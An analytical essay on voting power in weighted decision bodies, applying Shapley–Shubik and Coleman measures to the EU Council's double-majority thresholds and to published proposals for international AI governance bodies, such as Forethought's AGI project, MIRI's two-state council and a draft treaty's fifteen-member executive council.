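A member is pivotal for blocking a proposal in exactly as many orderings of the members as it is for passing one. Suppose members vote yes one at a time and member i's vote carries the proposal. The members ahead of i cannot pass it alone, but they can with i. Now reverse the order and let members refuse one at a time. The members who were behind i refuse first, but they cannot block the proposal by themselves, because i and those originally ahead of it could still pass it. Once i refuses too, the remaining members cannot pass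 the proposal, so i's refusal blocks it. Each ordering has exactly one reverse, so the two counts are equal.

Two rules can give members the same power indices but differ greatly in how easily proposals pass, as in the committee of three where A, B and C have 4, 2 and 1 votes. At a threshold of 5, refusals worth 3 votes are enough to block, so the dual rule has a threshold of 3. Petróczy and Csató find that each member has the same index under both rules. But A alone, or B and C together, can pass a proposal at a threshold of 3 and can only block one at 5. Decisiveness is 62.5% at a threshold of 3 and 37.5% at 5.

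A threshold of 3 out of 7 lets two opposing camps both win, and Felsenthal and Machover warn that such a committee could pass a bill one day and its opposite the next. Leech, following Coleman, replies that low thresholds make sense for some actions, such as raising a fire alarm, which anyone in a building can do alone. Suppose the seven states vote on emergency halts to training. A rule that lets any one state order a halt and a rule that requires all seven to agree have very different consequences for safety, but both give each state an index of 1/7. Under the first rule, each state has a power to initiate of 100% and a power to prevent of 0.8%. The second rule swaps these two figures.

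The random queue is usually described as if every member eventually votes yes, an assumption Luce and Raiffa criticised as early as 1957. In *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, Kurz and Napel (2018) instead let members vote yes or no as their turn comes, and call a member pivotal if its vote settles the result either way. They prove that a member's chance of being pivotal equals its Shapley–Shubik index whenever the probability of a particular split depends only on how many members vote yes, and not on which ones. Under any other pattern, they show, the two are not always equal. A pivotal member can therefore either pass or defeat a proposal, and the index adds the chances of both.

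Coleman's measures of the power to block and the power to act use the same hᵢ and differ only in the total they divide it by. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) attribute the symmetry between yes-power and no-power to the fact that the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf measures credit a member only when its vote alone would change the outcome. If a member's yes vote is decisive, its no vote would also be decisive with all other votes unchanged. They prefer a measure that also gives partial credit to members who contribute to a result without being decisive, which allows a member's yes-power and no-power to differ.

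No single value of the index separates members with a veto from those without one. Abizadeh and Vetta confirm that a veto player's index is at least one divided by the size of the smallest winning coalition, so a veto always gives a member some power. But a member can have a higher index without a veto than with one. In the seven-member body, a large state has an index of 31.0% without a veto at k = 4 and q = 64%, but 26.2% with a veto at k = 6 and q = 65%.

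The index can also be close to zero for a member that has some power to block. An elected member of the Security Council has an index of 0.19%, yet its departure would defeat 84 of the 848 winning coalitions. Its power to prevent is therefore 9.9%, while its power to initiate is 0.26%.

Coleman's deeper objection, as Felsenthal and Machover explain it, was that the index measures the share of a prize that a member could expect to win by bargaining, while most votes commit a body to an action whose consequences members cannot divide among themselves. A ban on training above some scale is such an action, since it applies to all members whether or not they voted for it. But if governments can attach conditions to a permit or claim part of the returns, the index measures what small states would be bargaining over.

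## What happens to power when the EU Council's thresholds are moved?

Raising or lowering the EU Council's two thresholds together can make decisions several times harder or easier to pass while leaving every government's share of power nearly unchanged. Petróczy and Csató found this by recalculating every member's Shapley–Shubik index under about 300 alternative rules. Earlier work had varied only the population threshold.

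### The rules they compared

The calculations cover the 27 current members, using populations from the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022). Petróczy and Csató vary the population threshold from 51% to 80% and the number of states required from 11 to 20. The current rule requires 65% of the population and 15 states. They stopped at 80% because Germany, with 18.59% of the population, could block decisions alone if the threshold were 82% or higher. They thought requiring fewer than 11 states would harm small members and requiring more than 20 would make it hard to pass anything.

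The calculations left out the clause that requires at least four states in a blocking minority, because the 21 groups of three states that it affects hardly change the indices. The clause does matter to the states in those groups. Fourteen of the groups consist of Germany, France and one other state, and under the clause they need a fourth state to block a proposal, though even one as small as Malta is enough.

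Under the present rule, power follows population fairly closely except among the smallest states.

| State | Share of population | Shapley–Shubik index | Index divided by population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.59% | 17.87% | 0.96 |
| France | 15.16% | 13.60% | 0.90 |
| Poland | 8.41% | 6.84% | 0.81 |
| Romania | 4.25% | 3.83% | 0.90 |
| Belgium | 2.60% | 2.62% | 1.01 |
| Croatia | 0.86% | 1.37% | 1.6 |
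| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% | about 7 |

### Who gains from each threshold

Germany almost always gains voting power when the population threshold rises or the state threshold falls. At every population threshold in the range, its power index would be at or above its present level if only 11 states were required, and at or below that level if 20 were. France and Italy follow a similar pattern.

Malta's index moves in the opposite direction, because nearly all of Malta's power comes from bringing the number of states in favour up to the threshold. Croatia's index moves the same way as Malta's, as does Belgium's, though less strongly.

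Moving the thresholds makes little difference to the Netherlands and Romania, which each have about 4% of the population, probably because they would have about the same power under either condition alone. A vote by count alone would give each of the 27 members 1/27 of the power, or 3.7%, and a vote by population alone would give these two close to their 4% share.

Poland has more voting power when fewer states are required, as expected for a large state, but its index is unusual in not moving steadily in one direction as the population threshold rises. With 15 states required, the index rises, levels off, rises again and then falls. Spain's index also peaks, at a population threshold of around 70–75%.

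Petróczy and Csató think the likely reason is how easily other states can replace a member. The widest gap between neighbours in the population ranking is between Poland, with 8.41%, and Romania, with 4.25%. If a coalition is six points short of the population threshold, Poland can make up the difference, but no smaller state can do so alone. If it is one point short, about nineteen states can each make up the difference, and most of them are interchangeable. Moving the threshold changes how many coalitions fall short by an amount that only a few states can supply. Petróczy and Csató call for more research on this explanation.

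The effect is larger in the seven-member body from the earlier sections, where each large state has 36% of the population, each medium state 11% and each small state 2%. In the table, the member-count threshold stays at four and only the population threshold changes.

| Population threshold | Each large state | Each medium state | Each small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 4.3% |
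| 65% | 42.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 39.8% | 8.1% | 1.4% |

At 60%, one large state can win without the other if both medium states and a small one join it, so a medium state's 11% is valuable. At 65%, the two large states supply all the population a proposal needs, and a medium state helps only by counting toward the required number of states. At 80%, the two large states and all three small ones have only 78% between them, so at least one medium state has to agree. The small states lose power at each step, as Malta does in the EU.

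### How easily the Council could act

Under the present rule, about 17.7 million of the Council's 134 million possible coalitions are winning, which gives a decisiveness index of 13.2%. Petróczy and Csató find that the index falls whenever the population threshold is raised above 68% or the number of states required above 16.

If the Council requires 17 states, no population threshold, however low, can bring decisiveness back to 13.2%. Only 16.6 million of the 134 million coalitions (12.4%) contain at least 17 states, and a population condition can only remove some of these. With 16 states the maximum is 22.1%, so 13.2% is not ruled out.

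Decisiveness is a poor forecast of how many laws would pass. Moberg, a civil servant who had observed some of the treaty negotiations, argued in a 2007 paper for the Elcano Royal Institute that such figures treat governments as if they voted once, independently, with no further bargaining. In practice, a blocked proposal goes back for more bargaining until enough governments can accept it. On this view, the thresholds determine which compromise emerges, but seldom whether there is one. This is a fair objection to reading 13.2% as a success rate, but it has less force when the index is used to compare rules. When more coalitions could pass a proposal, its supporters have more ways to assemble a majority and need to win over fewer governments with concessions.

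### The 60–60 proposal

The best-known suggestion for changing the thresholds came from the Group of Twelve (2023), a panel of French and German experts. They noted that smaller states fear domination because large ones can form blocking minorities much more easily. They suggested requiring 60% of the states, representing 60% of the population, as an example of a fairer balance. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *German-French group of experts present recommendations on EU reforms* (2023), the group was independent, although ministers from the two governments had launched it. Its proposal is therefore not Franco-German policy.

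The proposal moves both thresholds in the small states' favour. The shift is larger than the proposal's name suggests, because 60% of 27 states is 16.2, so 17 states, or 63% of the membership, would have to agree. Petróczy and Csató calculate that the change would reduce decisiveness from 13.2% to 8.4%, and point out that the group had not examined the effects.

The 60–60 rule would also spread power much more evenly. The paper measures inequality with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use for market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of the members' power indices. A rescaled version runs from 0, when all members have equal power, to 1, when one member has all of it. The paper's power indices for the present rule give a rescaled value of about 0.051, compared with 0.067 if power exactly matched population. The 60–60 rule would cut the present value by more than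 two-thirds. Power in the Council is now about as concentrated as in a body of 12 equal members, and under 60–60 it would resemble a body of 19 or more.

The opposite reform can also go too far. If the Council required only 11 or 12 states and a high share of the population, power would be distributed more unequally than population. Large states would have more power than their populations alone could justify, even though the rule is meant to restrain them.

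The Group of Twelve offered the new thresholds, which more than a third fewer coalitions could meet, as part of a bargain to make the EU better able to act. In exchange, governments would give up unanimity on the remaining policy questions, such as tax and foreign policy. Under unanimity, only one coalition in 134 million can pass a proposal, and the new thresholds would raise that share to 8.4%. But proposals would become harder to pass on matters that the Council already decides by qualified majority, which the Council says make up about 80% of its legislative work. The Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS, 2025) likewise judges that meaningful reform depends on large states offering smaller ones something in return, such as different thresholds.

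The Group of Twelve also suggested "unanimity minus one" for the most sensitive questions. No single government could then block a decision, but any two could, including Malta and Luxembourg, which together have a quarter of one percent of the EU's population.

### Reforms with small losses

Governments are likely to resist a reform that takes much of their power, so Petróczy and Csató also looked for rules that keep the largest loss for any state small. The best of these rules move both thresholds in the same direction, so that a state roughly recovers from one change the power it loses from the other.

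The worst-hit state would lose least if decisions required 61% of the population and 14 states. That state would be Spain, which would lose about 2% of its present power as its index fell from 9.15% to 8.97%. Decisiveness would rise to 20.8%. Requiring 57% and 13 states would raise decisiveness to 30.1%, but Germany would then lose most, with its index falling from 17.87% to about 17.3%. Poland would gain more than any other state from this second reform and nothing from the first.

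Raising the thresholds can also change decisiveness a great deal while barely changing members' power. If a proposal needed 17 states and 72% of the population, no member would lose more than 3.2% of its power, but decisiveness would fall to 4.2%. Decisiveness is seven times as high under the 57% rule, yet no member loses more than about a thirtieth of its present power under either rule, so a government that looked only at its Shapley–Shubik index would see almost no difference between them.

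Coleman's measures do change with the thresholds. Under the present rule, every state has 6.6 times as much power to prevent decisions as to initiate them. The ratio would be 2.3 if a decision needed 13 states and 57% of the population, 10.9 if it needed 60% of states and 60% of the population, and 22.8 if it needed 17 states and 72% of the population.

Every rule more decisive than the present one would reduce the power of either most states or the states where most people live. Only two rules would benefit both most states and the states where most people live. One requires 19 states with 79% of the population, the other 20 states with 80%, and under either rule at most 2.6% of coalitions could pass anything. Small adjustments to a proposal can still win it more support. With 14 states required, a population threshold of 63% would benefit seven states, while 62% would benefit twelve, with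 a larger share of the population.

### Which groups could block

The table shows the results of the previous section's blocking test for groups under each of these rules, again using the 2022 populations. The last two rows add a proposal from the European Parliament and a stricter rule already in the treaties.

| States and population required | Refusals that block by count | Population of the smallest such group | Population that blocks by weight | Decisiveness |
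|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states, 65% (present rule) | 13 | 9.6% | over 35% | 13.2% |
| 17 states, 60% (60–60) | 11 | 6.7% | over 40% | 8.4% |
| 14 states, 61% | 14 | 11.6% | over 39% | 20.8% |
| 13 states, 57% | 15 | 13.7% | over 43% | 30.1% |
| 18 states, 50% | 10 | 5.5% | over 50% | at most 6.1% |
| 20 states, 65% | 8 | 3.1% | over 35% | under 1% |

The thirteen smallest states, from Bulgaria down to Malta, can block a law together with 43 million people, fewer than Spain has. If both thresholds were 60%, the eleven smallest could block one with 30 million, fewer than Poland has. These groups change little from year to year. By the population figures for 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), they have 9.6% and 6.8% of the EU total.

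The 60–60 rule would also make blocking harder for the large states. The number of three-state groups with enough people to block would fall from 21 to 5, and all five include Germany. Each group would still need a fourth state to block.

Under the rule requiring 61% of the population and 14 states, the thirteen smallest states would lose their joint veto, even though no state's index would change by more than 3.5%. Each small state would keep its share of power, but every state would find it harder to block decisions. A small state that mainly wants protection could therefore reasonably reject the reform, whatever its index.

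The rule with 18 states comes from Guy Verhofstadt, who presented it in the debate recorded in the European Parliament's *Europos Parlamento pasiūlymai dėl Sutarčių keitimo (diskusijos)* (2023). He argued that small and medium states will not give up their own vetoes while France and Germany have what he called a de facto combined veto. Together those two have 33.75% of the population, slightly too little to block alone, so they need partners with only a small share of the population. With his threshold of 50%, they would need partners with more than 16%.

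The requirement of 20 states already applies in some cases. According to EUR-Lex, the treaties require 72% of the states to agree when the Council acts without a proposal from the European Commission (the EU's executive) or the EU's foreign policy chief. Eight states with 3.1% of the people can then block a decision. An AI body could also require fewer members to approve a safety rule proposed by its own technical staff than one drafted by a member.

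Moberg doubted in 2007 that moving the thresholds matters much. In that analysis, the state threshold would hardly ever decide a vote, wherever it was set, because it matters only when almost all the large states oppose almost all the small ones, which had probably never happened. If all coalitions are given equal weight, however, the state threshold blocks about a quarter of those that meet the population threshold. Roughly 18% of coalitions have 65% of the population, by an estimate that treats the smaller states' combined population as a bell curve, and 13.2% also have fifteen states. Moberg would answer that governments do not form the blocked coalitions, which seems right for farm subsidies or product standards. That answer is less reassuring for the licensing of frontier training, where the few states that are home to leading developers could easily be on one side and everyone else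 on the other.

### Applying the results to another body

Some of these findings, including the blocking arithmetic and the ceiling on decisiveness, depend only on the number of members and the number that must agree, so they hold for any body. The ceiling drops quickly as membership grows. If 60% of the members must agree, it is 12.4% in the EU but 2.8% in a body of a hundred states, before any population condition applies. Rounding matters most in small bodies. With seven members, a 60% threshold requires five to agree, or 71%.

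The smallest members' preference for a high member threshold and a low population threshold should also hold outside the EU, since the reason for it isn't specific to Europe. The members whose power barely changes when the thresholds move will probably again be those with about an average share of the weight, which is 4% in the EU and 2% in a body of fifty.

The EU results for large states apply less well to the seven-member body. Germany gains from higher population thresholds in the range that Petróczy and Csató tested, but none of those thresholds gives it a veto. In the seven-member body, a large state gains a lot of power when the threshold becomes high enough to give it a veto, then loses some of that power as the threshold rises further and medium states become necessary too.

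The threshold pairs recommended for the EU should not be used in other bodies. The rule requiring 61% of the population and 14 states works in the EU because five large states share two-thirds of the population and none of them has as much as a fifth. In a body where one member had 40% of the weight, a 61% threshold would give that member a veto, and changing the number of members required would not remove it.

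## How do the published proposals for an AI body share out power?

A member with 40% of the weight would not be unusually powerful in the AI bodies that researchers have proposed. Forethought's design gives the United States 52% of the votes. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the United States one vote in fifteen. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, the United States and China would decide everything jointly, and no other country would have a vote.

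Calculating a voting power index requires a list of members, their votes and a threshold, but some proposals leave these undecided. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and let an international agency adjust the limit as algorithms improve. Governments would negotiate the agency's design after joining, so the proposal has no voting rule to analyse.

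### One member with 52% of the votes

Forethought proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips.

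Countries' votes would depend on their equity. The US would invest enough to hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% in total, or 1.875% each if split equally. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, including non-members that have not trained frontier models without permission. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also buy shares, but without votes.

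Most decisions need a simple majority. The US holds a majority of the votes by itself, so it is pivotal in every ordering of the members and its power index is 1. Every other member's index is 0, and no combination of them can pass or block these decisions.

This rule seems to cover permission for members' own training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, because that permission is not on Forethought's list of major decisions, which need wider support. The list includes choosing the company that develops the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers set during training), amending the treaty and enforcing the project's agreements. A government could argue that refusing a run is a form of enforcement, but on a plain reading the US alone could approve or refuse a run in Germany or Japan. It would need other founders' support to punish a country that trained without permission.

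### Six founders out of nine

Under Forethought's summary, major decisions require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. This is a double majority that weights votes by equity instead of population. The summary doesn't specify whether the two-thirds of votes means two-thirds of the votes members hold or two-thirds of all equity, including unsold shares.

If only the founders' votes count, the US has 52 of 67 points (77.6%) and the other eight founders have 22.4%. The US can therefore meet the two-thirds weight threshold alone, and no group of founders can meet it without the US.

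The index has a simple form in any body with such a member. Every winning coalition must include it, and once it has joined, only the number of members still matters. If it arrives before place k, the proposal has to wait for the member in place k, which is then pivotal. If it arrives in place k or later, it is pivotal itself. It has n − k + 1 such places to arrive in, out of n equally likely ones, so its index is

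**(n − k + 1) / n**

The other n − 1 members share the remaining (k − 1)/n equally. With nine founders and a requirement of six, the US has an index of 4/9, or 44.4%, and each of the others has 5/72, or 6.9%.

As long as the US holds at least two-thirds of the votes counted, a larger equity stake gives it no more power over major decisions. Its power depends instead on the number of founders required. Each additional founder required shifts a ninth of the total power from the US to the other eight, so the US would have 5/9 of the power if five founders were required and 3/9 if seven were.

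Any four founders other than the US can block a major decision, because the US would then have only four partners left. The four with the fewest people are New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which together have about 90 million inhabitants and, under equal shares, 7.5% of the equity. Their joint veto comes entirely from the requirement for a minimum number of founders. Of the 512 possible coalitions of founders, 93 (18.2%) can pass a major decision. A founder other than the US has a power to prevent of 37.6% and a power to initiate of 8.4%.

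The result changes completely if the two-thirds refers to all equity, because unsold shares then have the same effect as votes against. Assuming that the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes at first, the nine founders together hold 67%, a third of a percentage point more than the 66.67% they need. If every founder's stake is larger than that margin, each has a veto and a power index of 1/9.

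Forethought's draft treaty text has a different rule, which requires two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions and does not mention the founders' agreement.

| Rule for major decisions | Votes counted | US | Each other founder | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes and six founders | Founders' votes | 44.4% | 6.9% | The US, or any four others |
| Two-thirds of votes and six founders | All equity | 11.1% | 11.1% | Any founder |
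| Two-thirds of votes only | Founders' votes | 100% | 0% | The US |
| Two-thirds of votes only | All equity | 11.1% | 11.1% | Any founder |

Forethought calls the note work in progress, so the missing requirement may be an oversight. It would be a serious one, because the separate rule for major decisions was meant to put meaningful limits on American power. If only the founders' votes counted, the treaty text would not limit that power at first. That would change once other countries held voting shares worth more than 11% of all equity, since the US would then have less than two-thirds of the votes and would need partners.

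### Why give the US so much?

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues mainly from feasibility. It says a design has to suit the US government to have a chance, because the US is the strongest country in AI and the likely alternative to an international project is US dominance. Its core idea is that the US runs the project day to day, while other countries get most of the benefits of an international project by influencing a small number of decisions. Forethought also expects this arrangement to make the project faster and less bureaucratic.

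The plan disadvantages everyone outside the group of nine, and Forethought concedes that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people. A small country in good standing would receive little more than an equal share of 5% of the equity. If about 180 countries qualified, each share would be less than 0.03% of the total equity. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board of governors, so a small country would have to invest that much to get a seat.

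There are precedents for weighted votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* recounts that the US could have built a satellite system alone, but gave up some control in Intelsat for the public relations benefits of an international organisation. The International Seabed Authority, which governments set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, lacks weighted voting, and the US did not join. The fusion project ITER gives the European Union 45% of the votes and other members about 10% each, but the EU's extra votes give it no advantage on decisions that require unanimity.

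Requiring separate majorities of votes and founders is also an established technique. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the legal scholar Zamora included "concurrent majorities" in a 1980 list of ways that voting procedures recognise inequality between states. The review also quotes Posner and Sykes, who say an advantage of high thresholds is that fewer states risk being outvoted.

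As well as using votes to restrain the US, Forethought proposes two safeguards to stop it from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. First, the project would encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, and distribute the parts among the nine founders, so that using the weights would take the consent of six. Each founder would have a power index of 1/9, and six could unlock the weights even if the US objected. Second, the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If any one of them could use a switch alone, each founder's index would again be 1/9. New Zealand would then be able to shut down the computers, despite having no power over ordinary votes.

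### Fifteen members with equal votes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* spreads formal power much more widely. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for preventing superintelligence. *Article III* creates an agency with a conference, where each party to the treaty has one vote, and an Executive Council of fifteen members. Five seats are designated for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with a fair distribution among the world's regions.

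Each council member has one vote and none has a veto. Since all fifteen members are interchangeable, each has an index of 1/15, or 6.7%, however many votes a decision needs.

*Article IV* bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets the council grant exemptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exemption takes a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, so any six members can block one. The US, China, Russia, France and the UK together are one vote short of a block, so the ten elected members could grant an exemption against their wishes.

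The Security Council also has five permanent and ten elected members, but its vetoes produce a very different distribution of power. An elected member is pivotal only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members come before it. There are 84 such coalitions, each with a probability of 8! × 6! / 15!, which gives the index of 0.19% cited earlier. The permanent members share the power that the elected members don't hold.

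| | UN Security Council | Executive Council, voting on exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 9 of 15, including all permanent members | 10 of 15 |
| Index of each permanent member | 19.6% | 6.7% |
| Index of each elected member | 0.19% | 6.7% |
| Ten elected members together | 1.9% | 66.7% |
| Who can block | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Any six members |
| Share of coalitions that can pass a decision | 2.6% | 15.1% |

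A permanent member of the Security Council has about 105 times the power of an elected member, while on the proposed council the two have equal power. But an elected state has that power only during its term. If 193 countries joined and the ten elected seats rotated evenly among the 188 without permanent seats, each of those states would be on the council about 5% of the time. Its power index would average 0.35% over the years, about a nineteenth of a permanent member's.

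The table covers only the council, but the agency's Director-General must also judge the exempted activity to be safe. This makes the Director-General a sixteenth participant, whose approval is required. A decision needs the Director-General and ten council members, so the formula for an indispensable member applies with n = 16 and k = 11. The Director-General's index is 6/16, or 37.5%, and each council member's falls to 1/24, or 4.2%.

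The official is less independent than this suggests, because ten votes are also enough to recall a Director-General and appoint another. The majority that wants an exemption could therefore replace an official who refused to declare it safe, though this would take time and attract attention.

A more serious weakness of the two-thirds requirement is that the council can change the FLOP limit itself by a majority of members present and voting, if the agency's technical staff propose the change. With every member voting, eight votes would be enough to raise the limit for the whole world, while exempting a single run from the existing limit would take ten. If only ten members attended, the minimum for a valid meeting, six votes would be enough to raise it. A minority relying on the two-thirds rule to stop large runs would therefore also have to watch for changes to the limit.

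The attendance requirement also lets six members block decisions that they could not defeat by voting. An ordinary proposal passes with eight votes in favour, so it can pass even if six members vote against it. If those six stay away, only nine members remain, which is too few for the council to decide anything.

The notes to the draft cite the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as forerunners. An AI treaty would have to create an inspection agency, whereas nuclear negotiators could assign inspections to one that already existed. It would be harder still to persuade the US and China to join a body in which each has a fifteenth of the power and the two together cannot block a decision.

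### Two governments deciding by consensus

The proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shares much of this draft's wording but replaces the council of fifteen with a council of two, the US and China. Both would have to agree to every decision the council took on its own initiative. The government that comes second is pivotal in both possible orderings, so each has an index of 1/2, and every other party to the agreement has an index of 0.

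American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would also have to approve in writing any individual training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and either side could withhold approval or demand changes. This would apply to a run in France or India as well as one in California, but the French or Indian government would have no vote on it.

The agreement's technical body would authorise exemptions above 10²⁴ FLOP, and either government could veto its decision. If the technical body counts as a participant, three parties have to agree and each has an index of 1/3. The two governments appoint the head of that body and can recall them, so its share is not fully independent of theirs.

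Scher and colleagues say that decision-making power should match geopolitical reality, though they do not present this arrangement as fair. They say no agreement is viable without both of the countries that lead in AI. Keeping the council small also makes the agreement easier to change as the technology changes. Both countries would do their own verification alongside the technical body's, because neither would trust the other's word.

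The council could invite other parties to its debates and give them sensitive information, but they would not vote. It could also admit new members, each with a veto. If it grew to five members under the same consensus rule, each index would be 1/5 for every member, and the share of coalitions able to pass a decision would drop from one in four to one in 32. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says the council might never grow beyond its first two members.

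### Approvers, weighted votes and a bloc of small states

In *Part III* of a study of hardware controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss voting rules that AI chips would help enforce. Each chip would contain a secure processor that limits what the chip can compute. Changing the limits would require digital signatures from governments, so a government that lost a vote would have to find a way round the hardware to ignore the result.

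In the basic version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal, a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers, who must all sign any change to the rules. With m approvers, each has a veto and a power index of 1/m. Aarne and Petrie like this arrangement because no government could use the rules to pursue its own political aims. But a new safety rule can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Adding approvers makes abuse harder but also raises the chance that one of them will tolerate high risks.

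The alternative is to require k of n votes for a change, where states may have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone. Otherwise the other states could, for example, pass a rule that slowed down the type of chip one country used, or press a leading developer to share its technology. Blocking a change alone takes n − k + 1 votes, one more than Aarne and Petrie state, because n − k votes against still leave k in favour. A supermajority without such vetoes could also restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. Governments might accept that if none of them knew whether theirs would be the state restrained.

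Giving several members individual vetoes limits which thresholds are possible. If a decision needs a share q of the weighted votes, a member needs more than 1 − q of them to block it alone. The shares of m members with vetoes can't add up to more than 100%, so q must be above 1 − 1/m. Two vetoes are possible at any threshold above 50%, but five require a threshold above 80%.

Suppose a body has 100 votes and needs 85 to change a rule. Five major powers have 16 votes each, just enough for each to veto a change alone, and twenty small states have one vote each. Once the major powers agree, they need only five small states to join them, though sixteen small states can together block a change. Each small state's power index is only about 0.012%, so the twenty together have 20% of the votes but 0.24% of the power.

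To give small states a reason to cooperate, Aarne and Petrie also suggest letting them act as one collective approver. In the same example, there would then be six approvers, and the bloc would have an index of 1/6 (16.7%). That is about seventy times the small states' combined index as separate voters, or 0.83% for each state if they shared it equally. If the bloc decided by simple majority, ten of the twenty small states could withhold its consent, instead of the sixteen needed before. The comparison assumes that the small states settle their position first and then vote as a unit, so a state outvoted within the bloc would have its vote counted towards a decision it opposed.

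The UN Security Council has a similar structure, with five permanent members that can each block a resolution and ten elected members that can block one only as a group. But a resolution needs only four of the ten elected members' votes, which the permanent members can usually hope to get. If it needed six, each elected member's power index would rise from 0.19% to 0.84%.

### A minority that can order a halt

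Nearly all these rules require broad support before a body can act. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would instead give a minority the power to stop AI development. An international organisation would concentrate most of the world's advanced computing power in a few monitored facilities. Around 30% of member states could activate remote off-switches, even if the organisation objected.

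The low threshold is meant to prevent a coalition of states from protecting a dangerous project by refusing to act, and to give smaller countries real power to intervene. Great-power vetoes are a known obstacle to enforcement, and the proposal cites Russia's veto of Security Council action over Syria's chemical weapons violations.

As with emergency halts in the seven-member body, the index does not show the difference between a member's power to start a halt and its power to prevent one. In a body of twenty with equal votes, each member has an index of 1/20 at any threshold. But if six members can order a halt, a member's power to initiate one is 53.6%, while its power to prevent one, which would take fifteen refusals, is 1.1%.

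The proposal also says that no handful of states should be able to abuse the switches. Whether the threshold prevents this depends on how many states join. At 30%, which the proposal uses as an illustration, three governments in a body of ten would be enough to use the switches. The proposal also allows for a threshold above half, which would protect better against abuse but remove the advantage for small states.

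Even with equal votes over the off-switches, states would also have unequal power to intervene. In extreme cases, states with the means could attack a data centre without asking anyone, whereas Malta, which has no missiles, could only help to trigger an off-switch. The data centres would be in remote places so that an attack would kill few people.

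## What would a worldwide double majority do, by population or by computing power?

No published proposal for an AI body combines a count of states with a count of people, as the EU Council does. If the whole world adopted the Council's rule, the two largest members would each have about 18% of the population and the smallest about 0.0001%. If negotiators weighted votes by computing power instead, one member would have more than 70% of the weight. The difference matters because a member that can block alone changes the power of all the others, as the seven-member body is small enough to show.

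### A lower population threshold for seven members

In that body, the two large states have 36% of the population each, the two medium states 11% each and the three small states 2% each. Without one of the large states, the other six members have 64% of the population, so each large state has a veto if the threshold is 65% but not if it is 55%. The table shows the effect when either four or five members must agree.

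| | k = 4, q = 65% | k = 4, q = 55% | k = 5, q = 65% | k = 5, q = 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each large state | 42.9% | 26.0% | 35.7% | 19.5% |
| Each medium state | 2.9% | 17.6% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Each small state | 2.9% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| Decisiveness | 20.3% | 31.3% | 12.5% | 18.8% |

The medium states gain most. At k = 4, every index is the same at 55% as at 60%, because one large state can again win without the other if both medium states and a small one join it. To block on weight, a large state now needs partners with more than 9% of the population. A medium state has enough, but the three small states together do not.

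Small states gain more at k = 5 than at k = 4, because a coalition with only one large state then needs two small states instead of one. A small state is pivotal when it joins four others that include both large states (six coalitions), or one large state, both medium states and another small one (four coalitions). Each coalition of four contributes 1/105, so a small state's index is 10/105, or 9.5%. A medium state is pivotal on the count in twelve coalitions of four. It is also pivotal on weight when it joins one large state, the other medium state and all three small ones, which together have 53% and need its 11%. There are two such coalitions, each contributing 1/42, so a medium state's index is 17/105, or 16.2%.

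### The EU thresholds with 193 states

The obvious membership for a worldwide body is the 193 members of the UN. The populations used here are the mid-2023 estimates from the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the current edition. The 193 states have about 8.05 billion people. Another 47 million live in places that are not UN members, including Taiwan. Manufacturers there package nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

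Since 55% of 193 is 106.15, a decision would need 107 states, and any 87 could block it. The table gives the smallest possible population of a blocking group at this and three other member-count thresholds.

| States required | Number that must agree | Refusals that block by count | Population of the smallest such group | Share of members' population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 97 | 278 million | 3.5% |
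| 55% | 107 | 87 | 197 million | 2.4% |
| 60% | 116 | 78 | 141 million | 1.7% |
| 67% | 130 | 64 | 73 million | 0.9% |

The 87 smallest states, from Tuvalu up to Nicaragua, have fewer people in total than Brazil. If the threshold were 67% of states, the 64 smallest could block with fewer people than Germany. In the EU, any thirteen states can block by count, and they have at least 9.6% of the EU's population, four times the 87 states' share of the world's. The worldwide share is lower because the world has many more very small states. Thirty-seven UN members have fewer than a million people.

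Eighty-seven governments would be hard to organise, but they don't all have to vote against a proposal to block it. If the threshold applies to the whole membership, abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against. The draft resolution on AI governance that a General Assembly committee approved in November had 79 votes in favour, which would leave it 28 short of the threshold.

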